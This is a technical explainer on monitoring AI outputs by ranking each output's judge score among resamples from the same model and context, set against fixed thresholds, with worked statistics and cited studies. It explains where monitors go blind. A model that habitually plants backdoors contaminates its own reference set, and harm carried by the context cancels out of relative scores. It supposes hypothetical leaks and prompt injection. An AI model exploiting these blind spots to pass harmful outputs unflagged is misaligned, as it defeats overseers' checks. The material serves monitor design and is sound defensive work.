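# Judging an AI model's output against other samples from the same model in the same context

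## Fixed thresholds and comparison with resamples

A monitor checks what a chatbot or AI agent writes or does and raises an alarm when something looks harmful. Most monitors score each output and compare the score with a fixed cut-off. A less common method draws more outputs from the same model in the same situation and checks how the actual output ranks among them. A middling score can then stand out because the model's other outputs score close to zero, and a high score can turn out to be ordinary for the task. The practical question is when a monitor should use this comparison instead of the cut-off, or alongside it.

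### A model as a probability distribution

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a sampling procedure picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) defines a language model as a function that takes a string, the prompt, and returns a probability distribution over finite strings. Two calls with the same prompt are two draws from that distribution, so they can return different text.

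An agent's *context* is everything the model conditions on when it produces an output: its instructions, the conversation so far, the results of tool calls and, if the developer keeps it, the model's earlier reasoning. The *policy* is the model's probability distribution over outputs in each context. A *resample* is another output from the same model with the same settings and context.

That definition includes the settings because they change the distribution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) represents a model as π(y | x; φ), the probability of output y given prompt x and decoding settings φ. One such setting is temperature, which controls how often sampling departs from the most likely token. If the model always takes the most likely token, it gives the same output every time, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*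 (2026) explains. Nine resamples would then be identical, with no spread to compare an output against.

Drawing resamples from a chatbot requires no special access. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) fix the prompt and decoding settings, run the task N times, each in a fresh session, and tabulate the responses. They treat the runs as independent draws but concede that an outsider using a closed model through its API cannot verify that they are independent.

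### The usual monitor

The *judge* is the part of a monitor that assigns the score. It can be a second language model, a trained classifier or a set of rules. A *fixed threshold* is one cut-off on the score that the monitor applies in every context. In an early example, *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) used a version of GPT-3.5 as the judge, which gave each of an agent's actions a safety score from 0 to 100. They tried every possible threshold, found that 68 worked best on their training data, and used it for 29 different kinds of task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and sets the threshold according to how many false alarms human reviewers have time to read.

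The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless outputs that a monitor flags. Lowering it usually means missing more harmful outputs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that decides whether the company's coding agent may run a command. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a second stage, which reasons at more length about actions the first one flagged, lowered that to 0.4%. However, the share of real oversteps missed, in a small set of 52, rose from 6.6% to 17%.

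A monitor of this sort can still be far better than the human check it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the monitor blocked 89%. The monitor outputs only yes or no, so resamples would add little beyond a count of how many it would also block.

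A second measure, the *AUC*, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad output scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pramod and colleagues tested judges on prompt injection, an attack in which a web page or email contains instructions that hijack the agent. Judges that looked at the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.99, while those that looked at the content of the conversation reached 0.52. But a classifier with a fairly high AUC can still detect poorly at any threshold a company could use in practice. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured an AUC of 0.85 for the classifier Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in indirect wording. At the threshold where it flags 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 40% of these harmful requests.

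There is a good case for a fixed threshold because it needs almost no computation beyond the judge's and can come with a guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets one threshold from labelled examples so that the false alarm rate stays below a chosen level. On mathematical reasoning and on conversations with people trying to provoke harmful answers, this threshold was competitive with more elaborate sequential tests and raised alarms earlier. The guarantee requires that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the outputs being monitored. It also applies only to the average over that mix of tasks, so the false alarm rate can still be far too high on one of them.

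### Two tasks, one threshold

Suppose an office uses one AI model for two jobs, and a judge scores every output for suspicion from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50. The first job is writing tests that try to break into the office's own login page, a routine task in security software. Harmless outputs for this job score around 60 because they are full of passwords and attack code. The second job is writing letters to customers, where harmless outputs score around 10.

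The monitor now flags nearly all harmless security work. Then the model writes a letter that quietly includes another customer's account number. The judge gives it 40, which is four times the usual score for a letter but still below the alarm threshold. Raising the threshold to 70 would stop the false alarms but still miss the letter, while lowering it to 30 would catch the letter but leave the false alarms in place.

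The problem comes from the *context shift*, the part of a score that is due to the context and shared by all outputs produced in it. Here it puts the security task 50 points above the letters. The overall false positive rate can hide this problem. If security work makes up one task in twenty and the monitor flags all of it and nothing else, the overall rate is 5%, which might be the rate the office asked for.

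Pooling the tasks also lowers the AUC. Suppose bad letters score 40, sabotaged security code scores 90, and each task makes up half of the good outputs and half of the bad ones. Within each task, the judge scores every bad output above every good one, so the AUC is 1. Across both tasks, a bad letter at 40 scores below harmless security code at 60. These pairs make up a quarter of all pairings of a good output with a bad one, so the AUC drops to 0.75.

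Now draw nine resamples for each of two actual outputs: the letter, and a harmless piece of security code that scored 62. The resamples form the *reference set*, the cases against which the monitor judges an output. A *relative score* is an output's score compared with the scores of its reference set, either as a rank or as a difference from their mean. To express the rank as a number, count the resamples that score at least as high as the output and compute

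rank p-value = (1 + that count) / (1 + number of resamples).

The formula is standard in conformal anomaly detection, a family of methods for deciding whether a new case fits a set of earlier cases. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) uses it in that form. Adding the 1s counts the output as a member of its own comparison group, so the result is never zero.

| | Security task | Letter |
|---|---|---|
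| Scores of the nine resamples | 55, 57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 63, 63, 64 | 5, 8, 8, 9, 10, 10, 12, 13, 15 |
| Score of the actual output | 62 | 40 |
| Fixed threshold of 50 | alarm | no alarm |
| Resamples scoring at least as high | 3 | 0 |
| Rank p-value | (1 + 3) / (1 + 9) = 0.4 | (1 + 0) / (1 + 9) = 0.1 |
| Difference from the resamples' mean | 62 − 60 = 2 | 40 − 10 = 30 |

The order has reversed, with the security code in the middle of its group and the letter at the top of its own. But 0.1 is the lowest p-value that nine resamples allow, and a dull letter with a score of 16 would have received it as well. The two letters would have the same rank, even though the leaking letter is 30 points above the mean and the dull one only 6. A monitor that flags every rank p-value of 0.1 can also be expected to flag up to one in ten harmless outputs. A stricter cut-off needs more resamples, each of which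 requires another run of the model.

Real monitors show similar gaps in false-alarm rates between contexts. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. With the same thresholds, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and 5.73% of 750 harmless questions about security. The first figure counts whole sessions, while the second counts single requests. A long session has many more chances for a false alarm, so this difference probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

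Alfano and colleagues adjust for one shift they knew about. They set separate thresholds for what users ask and what the model does, because harmless text scores differently in the two roles. The invented office could do the same without any resamples, using a threshold of 75 for security work and 25 for letters. This takes less compute than resampling if somebody has already sorted and measured the tasks. Resamples are more useful when a task fits no category, because they supply a reference set for a context nobody foresaw.

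### Three questions that resamples can answer

The same nine resamples can serve quite different purposes, and an answer to one question is easy to mistake for an answer to another.

A customer who pays for access to a large model may suspect that the provider is serving a cheaper, compressed version. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests for this by statistically comparing two distributions. Zhu and colleagues instead take one response from the provider and several from a trusted copy of the model for each of many prompts. They rank the provider's response among the trusted ones and test whether the ranks are spread evenly across prompts. They need many prompts because a single response is weak evidence. A participant interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) complained that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B." The score used for ranking measures how far down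 the trusted model's list of likely next tokens each actual token stood, and does not measure harm.

**Is this output unusual for this model here?** The relative score proper addresses this question, which is the one the office asked about its letter. The question assumes the model's identity is known and concerns one output in one context. Whether an output counts as unusual depends on the score. A rhyming letter would be rare among the resamples, yet a judge of suspicion might give it 12, and its rank would be unremarkable. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) uses a different score to compare an agent's original run with resampled runs, measuring, for instance, how many of them open with the same type of action. It does this to estimate the agent's uncertainty, and an uncertain agent need not be a suspicious one.

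One measure is how often the model produces a given kind of output in a context, regardless of the particular output being judged. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) define the risk of a context as the probability that an output sampled from the model in that context is harmful. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When they generated one output per request by always choosing the most likely token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they drew 10,000 samples per request, 74.0% produced at least one. Others measure the frequency across a population of prompts. OpenAI's deployment simulation does this for prompts like those of real users, although *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that it loses resolution when the behaviour is rare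 enough.

These methods can give very different results. Suppose the model in the office often leaves a backdoor when it writes security code, and the judge scores each such output 85. The actual output has the flaw, and so do seven of the nine resamples. The rank p-value is (1 + 7) / (1 + 9) = 0.8, so the output looks ordinary. This is called *contamination*, because the reference set contains the behaviour that the monitor should catch. A test of the model's identity would not flag the output either, since the stated model did write the code. The estimated frequency, seven in nine, would be alarming, and a fixed threshold of 70 would have caught the output without any resamples.

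## What a rank among resamples can show

The letter that leaked an account number outscored all nine of its resamples, which gave it a rank p-value of 0.1. An output outscores nine resamples by chance one time in ten, whatever the model, task or judge. This follows from a short probability argument, which also limits what such a rank can show.

### Why every rank is equally likely

Suppose we draw n + 1 outputs independently from the policy in one context, send one to the customer, and keep the other n as resamples. All of them come from the same distribution, so only the label "actual" distinguishes the one that was sent. Draws are *exchangeable* if their joint distribution is the same in any order, so a draw's position carries no information about its value. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, as Kuchibhotla (2020) explains in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction,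 and Rank Tests*.

Next, the judge scores all n + 1 outputs by the same rule, with no hint about which one is the actual output. The scores are then exchangeable too. If no scores tie, exactly one output has the highest score, and each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to be that one. The actual output therefore ranks first with probability 1/(n + 1). The same reasoning applies to every other rank, so all ranks are equally likely.

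This proof holds whatever the outputs contain. A monitor that flags only the top rank among nine resamples will flag a tenth of a model's letters, whether the model always writes harmless ones or leaks an account number every time. This limits how many harmful outputs the monitor can catch. If half of the outputs in a context are harmful and the monitor flags a tenth of all outputs, it misses at least four-fifths of the harmful ones, even with a perfect judge.

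The quality of the judge doesn't matter for this result either. Statisticians use the same fact in the conditional randomization test, which checks whether a variable has any bearing on an outcome once the other variables are known. They redraw the variable many times with the others held fixed, compute a statistic each time, and rank the real data's statistic among the results. *Deploying the Conditional Randomization Test in High Multiplicity Problems* (2021) points out that if the variable has no bearing, the rank is uniform for any choice of statistic. A judge that gave out random numbers would also flag exactly 1/(n + 1) of outputs, so hitting the intended alarm rate doesn't show that a monitor's judge measures anything.

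The chance of at least one flag also grows over a long task. With 99 resamples at every step, the monitor flags each step with probability 1/100, whatever happened earlier. Over a hundred steps, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, whether or not the agent is harmful.

### A null hypothesis that is always true

The same formula can do more in anomaly detection, where it helps separate unusual cases from ordinary ones. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) test whether a new case comes from the same distribution as a clean set of n ordinary cases, such as legitimate card payments. They rank the new case's score among the scores of the ordinary cases to get a *conformal p-value*. For a legitimate payment, this p-value is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1, so a cut-off of 0.1 flags at most a tenth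 of legitimate payments. It can flag a much larger share of fraudulent payments, because they come from a different distribution.

The null hypothesis in that test is that the new case comes from the same distribution as the reference set. When the reference set consists of resamples, the null hypothesis is true for every output the policy produces, including harmful ones. A low rank p-value then shows only that the output's score is among the highest this policy gets in this context. To treat it as a warning, the operator also has to assume that harmful outputs are rare in the context and that the judge usually scores them above harmless ones.

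Overlooking this can make a monitor useless. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values work with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the expected share of false discoveries among flagged cases. Suppose a company applies the procedure at a level of 10% to a thousand outputs, each ranked among its own resamples. Every null hypothesis is true, so any flag counts as a false discovery. At least nine times out of ten, the procedure will flag nothing, however many of the outputs are harmful.

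### Conditions for a uniform rank

Ties are common when a judge gives whole-number scores. The formula counts a tied resample as scoring at least as high as the output, so a tie can only raise the p-value, and the monitor still flags at most 1/(n + 1) of outputs. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), which also uses the name "rank p-value", notes that this p-value remains valid with ties. But with ties, the monitor may flag far fewer outputs than the limit allows. Suppose a judge answers only yes or no, and says yes to 8% of the outputs in some context. An output beats nine resamples only if it gets a yes and they all get a no, which happens 0.08 × 0.92⁹ = 3.8% of the time, well below the 10% limit. Kuchibhotla makes the ranks exactly uniform again by adding a tiny random number to every score, but the order of tied outputs is then random.

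The resamples must also be fresh draws. Asking the model to rewrite the actual output nine times would not work, even if each rewrite looked like a typical output. *Monte Carlo testing* (Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example in which the observed value X is standard normal and each copy is −0.8X plus enough independent noise to make the copy standard normal too. When X is moderately high, the copies are nearly all lower, so X looks extreme. With a very large number of copies, a test that should reject 5% of the time rejects about 29% of the time. The test fails because X and the copies are not exchangeable as a whole collection, even though each copy on its own is exchangeable with X.

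A small mismatch between the two distributions distorts the p-values less. Suppose the resamples come from a slightly different version of the model, and the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the two versions. A theorem in the same paper then implies that the share of outputs with a p-value of at most 0.1 is no more than 0.1 + ε.

Reusing resamples causes a subtler problem. Bates and colleagues stress that the guarantee for conformal p-values holds on average over possible reference sets. Suppose the office draws nine resamples once for a common type of letter and compares every later letter with them. There is about a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that all nine fall in the lower 80% of the score distribution, in which case the monitor will flag more than a fifth of all later letters instead of a tenth. Drawing new resamples for each letter avoids the problem, but the office then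 has to generate nine more samples every time.

### The same fact for single tokens

Whoever runs a language model can usually read its probability for every possible next token. A monitor can then, without resampling, compare the sampled token with the exact average over all the tokens the model could have drawn. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) examine this idea in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a running total that statisticians use to detect when a process changes.

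Let ℓ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the token it sampled. Before the draw, the expected value of ℓ is −H, where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. The centred score ℓ + H therefore has a mean of zero at every step. For example, if the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, H is 0.33. The centred score is then +0.22 nine times in ten and −1.98 one time in ten, which averages to zero.

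This is true whether the model is solving an equation or leaking an account number, because in both cases it samples from its own distribution. Ettifouri and colleagues call the result "a valid sampling-consistency statement, but not a health signal." They were concerned with small reasoning models that get stuck repeating themselves. In a confident loop, the model gives nearly all the probability to the next repeated token, so ℓ and H are both close to zero and the centred score barely moves.

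The paper's own monitor measures repetition directly, along with several signs of uncertainty. It ranks each stretch against stored scores for the same part of a solution, using a formula of the same form as the rank p-value. A loop can stand out here because the stored scores don't come from the looping model's current distribution. When the monitor flagged a stretch, the system went back and generated it again. This raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.4% on the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark, but made no measurable difference on the harder Omni-MATH.

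### When subtracting the context helps

Ranking an output among its resamples discards whatever the outputs in a context have in common. This helps if the common part is large and unrelated to harm. A simple model shows how much it helps.

Suppose the score of a harmless output is the sum of a context shift with variance T² and individual variation with variance S². The two terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Kuchibhotla uses this construction, a shared random term plus independent individual ones, as an example of values that are exchangeable but not independent. A harmful output scores D higher on average. Assume that harmful outputs are equally common in every context and that all the resamples are harmless.

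A fixed threshold treats scores from all contexts alike, so both sources of variation count. Harmful and harmless scores differ by D on average, and each group has a standard deviation of √(S² + T²). Measured in standard deviations, the separation between the groups is

D / √(S² + T²).

Now subtract the mean score of n resamples from the output's score. The context shift is present in both, so it cancels. This leaves the output's own variation, S², and the error in the mean of the resamples, S²/n. The separation becomes

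D / (S·√(1 + 1/n)).

In this example, D = 2, S = 1 and T = 2, so contexts differ from one another more than outputs differ within a context. The AUC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The share of harmful outputs caught at a false positive rate of 1% is Φ(separation − 2.33).

| Score | Separation | AUC | Harmful outputs caught at a 1% false positive rate |
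|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, fixed threshold | 0.89 | 0.74 | 8% |
| Minus one resample | 1.41 | 0.84 | 18% |
| Minus the mean of 10 resamples | 1.91 | 0.91 | 34% |
| Minus the mean of unlimited resamples | 2.00 | 0.92 | 37% |

In the table, which uses the difference from the mean, ten resamples multiply the detection rate by more than four, and further ones add little. A rank among ten resamples can't give a false positive rate as low as 1%, because 1 in 11 harmless outputs, or about 9%, takes the top rank. At that 9% rate, flagging the top rank catches 66% of harmful outputs, compared with 72% for the difference from the mean and 33% for the fixed threshold.

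The rank does slightly worse than the difference because it ignores how far an output scores above the others. But its false positive rate is the same for any distribution of scores. A cut-off on the difference that gives a 1% false positive rate in a context where S is 1 will flag about 12% of harmless outputs in a context where S is 2.

Setting the two separations equal gives the break-even point. S² + T² must equal S² + S²/n, so

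T² = S²/n.

Whether subtraction helps does not depend on D, the size of the harm. With ten resamples, it helps when the variance between contexts exceeds a tenth of the variance within them. With one resample, the variance between contexts must exceed the full variance within them. In the office example, harmless scores have a standard deviation of about 3 in each job, and the two jobs' averages lie 25 points on either side of their midpoint. T is therefore 25, well above the break-even value of 1 for nine resamples.

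Below the break-even point, the error in the resamples' mean adds more noise than the subtraction removes. A monitor could then subtract only part of the mean. In this model the best fraction is T²/(T² + S²/n), which is one half at the break-even point and close to 1 when contexts differ a lot. To calculate this fraction, the operator has to estimate both variances from earlier outputs.

### When the context carries the harm

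All of this assumes that the context shift is unrelated to harm, which is often false. If a user asks for a phishing email and the model writes one every time, the resamples score about as high as the actual email. The email's relative score is therefore close to zero, and the harm goes unnoticed, as it did with the backdoors in the security code.

In the model, this means D belongs to the context and raises the resamples' scores as much as the output's. Subtracting the resamples' mean score removes D along with the context shift. Harmful and harmless outputs then have the same distribution of relative scores, so the AUC is 0.5 and a monitor with a 1% false positive rate catches 1% of the harmful outputs. The fixed threshold still has an AUC of 0.74 and catches 8%.

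Many cases will lie in between. An ambiguous request may raise the scores of all outputs somewhat, and those of the worst answers even more. If a fraction f of D comes from the context, the separation after subtraction is (1 − f)·D / (S·√(1 + 1/n)). With ten resamples and the numbers above, which describe a setting where contexts differ a lot, the relative score beats the fixed threshold only if f is below 0.53.

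### AUC within a context and across contexts

Published AUCs often hide which of these situations applies. The *AUC within a context* compares bad outputs only with good ones from the same context. The *pooled AUC* compares every bad output with every good one, whatever their contexts. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relation between them as

pooled AUC = w × AUC within contexts + (1 − w) × AUC between contexts,

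where w is the share of good–bad pairs that come from the same context. In the office example w is ½, which splits the pooled AUC of 0.75 into ½ × 1 + ½ × ½.

With hundreds of contexts, w is close to zero, and the pooled AUC depends almost entirely on comparisons between contexts. This matters in research on predicting whether an AI agent will fail at a task. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) describe two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run only by its task's failure rate has a pooled AUC of 0.90. Within each task its AUC is exactly 0.5, because all ten runs get the same score. On a full benchmark, such a predictor reached a pooled AUC of 0.945.

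Predictors that do use data from the run can have the same weakness. Bulut reconstructed a published method that uses a model's internal activations to predict, after four tokens, whether its answer to a maths problem will be correct. The AUC was 0.849 when answers to all the problems were pooled, but 0.496, no better than guessing, when answers were compared only within the same problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested a measure of how certain a model was of its tokens. The measure ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one in 80.1% of pairs from different questions, but in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. The pooled AUC was 0.799, close to the first figure, because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

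These studies measure failure and error, not harm, but the arithmetic is the same. Subtracting each task's average would reduce the failure-rate predictor to zero everywhere. That would discard information useful for choosing which tasks deserve more computing time, but nothing that helps decide whether to stop a particular run. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget, allocating the budget by task beat schemes that only stopped runs early. Stopping runs became worthwhile when a monitor's within-task AUC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, while the early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

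Pooling can also make a judge look worse than it is, as in the office. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009) show both effects for medical tests in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*. In their simulated example, a test separates sick from healthy people equally well at two study centres, but healthy people score higher at one of them. If half of the people at each centre are sick, pooling makes the test look worse than it is at either centre. If 83% are sick at the high-scoring centre and 36% at the other, pooling makes it look better, because the centre itself helps to predict who is sick. Janes and colleagues correct for this by finding each sick person's percentile among the healthy people at the same centre, which is a relative score with only healthy people in the reference set. This is equivalent to giving each centre its own threshold, chosen so that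 the false positive rate is the same at both.

A monitor with a single threshold for all conversations needs a high pooled AUC, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) points out. The paper tests monitors on written explanations of a model's internal activations. Each monitor has to rank a true description of a conversation above eight false ones, and the paper averages the resulting AUCs over conversations. This average describes a monitor that may use a different threshold for each conversation. It shows that the explanations contain useful information, but a deployed monitor with a single threshold might be unable to use it.

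Subtracting a context's mean shifts all its scores by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Relative scoring therefore can't make a judge better at telling outputs apart within a context. It can only make scores from different contexts comparable, which in the model above lifts the pooled AUC from 0.74 towards the AUC within contexts, 0.92. An operator with labelled examples can check for this gap in advance. If the AUC within contexts is well above the pooled AUC, resamples should help. If it is well below, the context carries much of the signal, which subtraction would remove.

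The AUC within contexts leaves out any context in which every output is harmful, because such a context contains no good–bad pairs. It would therefore leave out the phishing request, which the monitor should catch. In the three main collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, only 22% to 28% of the combinations of model and task had both successes and failures.

If the context helps predict the outcome, Janes and colleagues recommend combining it with the test result instead of adjusting the result for it. A monitor would then use the resamples' mean as a second signal, alongside the output's difference from that mean. Suppose half of D comes from the context and the other numbers stay as before. With ten resamples, the fixed threshold has an AUC of 0.74 and the difference alone has 0.75. The best weighted sum of the two signals has 0.78, with 3.5 times as much weight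 on the difference as on the mean. Finding such weights in practice requires labelled examples of harm, while using the rank or the difference alone does not.

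## How many resamples a quantile needs

The rank p-value from n resamples can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so flagging only 1% of outputs takes at least 99 resamples per output, and flagging only 0.1% takes at least 999. To keep the chance of any flag in a hundred-step task to 1%, the monitor can flag only 0.01% of steps, which takes at least 9,999 resamples per step.

Few outputs need that many draws, though. Usually one of the first few resamples scores higher than the output, which rules out an alarm, so the monitor can stop. For a 1% alarm, the monitor draws about five resamples per output on average.

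### Why 100 resamples can be worse than 99

More resamples do not always make a better monitor. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves this for permutation tests, which shuffle the labels in a dataset many times and use the same formula as the rank p-value.

This happens because the limit on how many resamples can score higher than a flagged output is a whole number. For a 1% alarm, that limit is zero for every n from 99 to 198, so each resample added in that range makes the output less likely to be flagged. Suppose only 0.5% of the policy's outputs score as high as the one being tested. The monitor flags it 61% of the time with 99 resamples, but only 37% of the time with 198. At 199 the limit rises to one, and the detection rate jumps to 74%.

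The monitor with 198 resamples flags one output in 199, about half the 1% rate the operator intended. Cha and colleagues recommend choosing the number of resamples, n, so that (n + 1) times the alarm rate is a whole number. For a 1% alarm rate, this means using 99, 199 or 299 resamples, and so on, rather than 100 or 200.

### How precise an estimated rank is

Let q be the share of the policy's outputs in this context that score at least as high as the output in question. An output at the 99th percentile has q = 0.01. Each resample scores at least as high with probability q, independently of the others, so the estimated share has a standard error of

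√(q(1 − q)/n).

With 99 resamples, the standard error of q is 0.05 for an output in the middle of the distribution and 0.01 for one at the 99th percentile, where q is itself 0.01. Reducing the error at the 99th percentile to a tenth of q takes 9,900 resamples.

An alarm based on 99 resamples is correspondingly noisy. The monitor flags an output only if all 99 score lower, which happens with probability (1 − q)⁹⁹, where q is the probability that a single resample scores higher. This is 91% for an output at the 99.9th percentile, 37% at the 99th and 14% at the 98th. A second set of resamples could reverse the verdict on any of these outputs. Averaged over all outputs, the probability is still exactly 1%, so the alarm rate is right even though many individual verdicts depend partly on luck.

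Even with many samples, a test can put a p-value on the wrong side of a nearby cut-off. Stoepker and Castro (2024), in *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values*, give an example with a true p-value of 0.06 and a cut-off of 0.05, where a test with 1,000 samples puts the p-value below the cut-off 7.8% of the time.

An operator who stores one reference set and ranks many later outputs against it has a harder problem, because the estimated share must be accurate at every score at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers this case. The probability that the estimate is off by more than ε at any score is at most

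2·exp(−2nε²).

An error of 0.01 with 95% confidence requires n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 resamples. This bound holds for any distribution of scores. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) applies it to stored completions in training. For a single output, the same accuracy requires roughly 9,600 resamples if the output is at the median and 380 if it is at the 99th percentile.

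Even 18,400 samples are too few for a 1% alarm, since an error of 0.01 is as big as the alarm rate. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take a hundred times as many samples. That might be worth doing for a form letter that the office sends every day, but an agent's contexts almost never repeat, so its operator would have to draw a new set of samples at each step.

### Stopping at the first higher score

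In 1991 the statisticians Besag and Clifford proposed drawing up to N comparison samples one at a time, stopping early once h of them had scored at least as high as the observed value. In the simplest version, where h is 1, the monitor stops at the first resample that scores at least as high as the output and raises an alarm only if it draws all N without finding one. With N = 99 and a 1% alarm threshold, it raises the same alarms as a monitor that always draws 99, because a single such resample lifts the p-value to 0.02.

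The expected number of draws follows from the uniform ranks derived earlier. The monitor makes draw number t only if the output has outscored the t − 1 resamples before it. The output then ranks first among t outputs, which has probability 1/t. Adding up these probabilities gives

expected draws = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N = H_N,

which is called the N-th harmonic number. It is about 5.2 for N = 99 and 7.5 for N = 999. For the 9,999 resamples of the hundred-step task it is 9.8, so an alarm that is a hundred times stricter doesn't even double the average cost.

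Half of all outputs need one draw, and nine in ten need at most nine. One in a hundred goes through all 99 draws and raises an alarm. These figures are the same for any model and any judge, however often the model misbehaves, so an operator can plan for them. Ties lower the average number of draws, because a tied resample also ends the sampling. The outputs the monitor is meant to catch need the most draws. A letter that scores far above anything the model normally writes always takes all 99.

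Raising h and N together makes the verdicts more reliable. In general the expected number of draws is h + h(H_N − H_h). Each monitor in this table flags 1% of outputs overall.

| Cap N | Stops at | Mean draws | Flagged at the 99.9th percentile | At the 99.5th | At the 99th | At the 98th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | first higher score | 5.2 | 91% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 199 | second | 10.7 | 98% | 74% | 41% | 9% |
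| 999 | tenth | 56 | over 99.9% | 97% | 46% | 0.5% |

The procedure in the last row matches the accuracy of 999 resamples while using an average of 56. Whether that accuracy is worth ten times the compute of the first row depends on how far harmful outputs stand out from the rest by score. If they score above everything else the model writes, the procedure in the first row catches nearly all of them.

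Statisticians still use the rule when each draw takes a lot of computation. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) applies it, with a cap, to tests in which every draw requires refitting a model, and reports that it typically needs far fewer draws than the fixed budget.

If a monitor also uses the difference between the output's score and the resamples' mean score, stopping after one or two draws gives it a poor estimate of the context shift. An operator who wants to use this difference could always draw ten resamples, which provide most of its benefit, and continue only if none of them scores as high as the output.

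### What newer sequential methods guarantee

Besag and Clifford's p-value is valid only if the monitor follows its stopping rule. An operator who runs out of compute at draw 40, or who wants to continue past the stopping point, has no guarantee of validity. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) removes this restriction with *anytime-valid* p-values, which remain valid whenever the operator chooses to stop.

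They describe the test as a game. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets, before each draw, on whether the next resample will score lower than the output. The odds are fair if the output and the resamples are exchangeable. Once the output has outscored the first t − 1 resamples, the next one also scores lower with probability t/(t + 1), so a winning stake is multiplied by (t + 1)/t. A gambler who stakes everything on a lower score each time has two dollars after one lower resample, three after two, and n + 1 after n, but loses it all when a resample scores higher.

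In a fair game, a gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars, whenever they decide to leave. The anytime-valid p-value is therefore 1 divided by the largest fortune so far. If the gambler stakes everything each time, the p-value reaches 1% after 99 lower resamples, which is again Besag and Clifford's simplest rule. Fischer and Ramdas also construct more cautious bets that leave the gambler some money after a few higher scores. In their simulations, tests using these bets tend to stop sooner than the older rule without missing more detections.

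*Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) uses a simpler method, which calculates the p-value as if every remaining draw will score higher. Suppose the rule is to stop at the tenth higher score. If the first 190 resamples all score lower, the worst case is that the next ten all score higher, which would give a p-value of 10/200, or 5%, so an alarm at the 5% level is already certain. An operator who had planned to draw 999 resamples and use the ordinary formula would need at least 950 of them to be sure of the same result.

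All these guarantees concern the average over outputs. They keep the alarm rate at or below the chosen level, but they don't limit the chance that a particular output gets the wrong verdict through unlucky resamples. Stoepker and Castro call that chance the *resampling risk*, and controlling it costs much more. They compared three methods 10,000 times on one dataset, with a true p-value of 0.024 and a cut-off of 0.05:

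| Method | Mean draws | Wrong verdicts | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Ramdas | 167 | 1.72% | the average error rate, at any stopping time |
| Gandy (2009) | 885 | none | a resampling risk of at most 0.1% |
| Stoepker and Castro | 1,821 | none | the average error rate, and a p-value that is very unlikely to be too small |

Gandy's method may never stop if the true p-value equals the cut-off. Unlike the other two, it also can't continue after reaching a verdict.

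A run of draws below the observed value is weaker evidence than it looks that the value is unusually high. Stoepker and Castro consider 30 draws that all fall below the observed value, with a p-value cut-off of 5%. If the true p-value were exactly 5%, this would still happen 21% of the time. Reducing that chance to one in 100,000 takes 225 such draws in a row.

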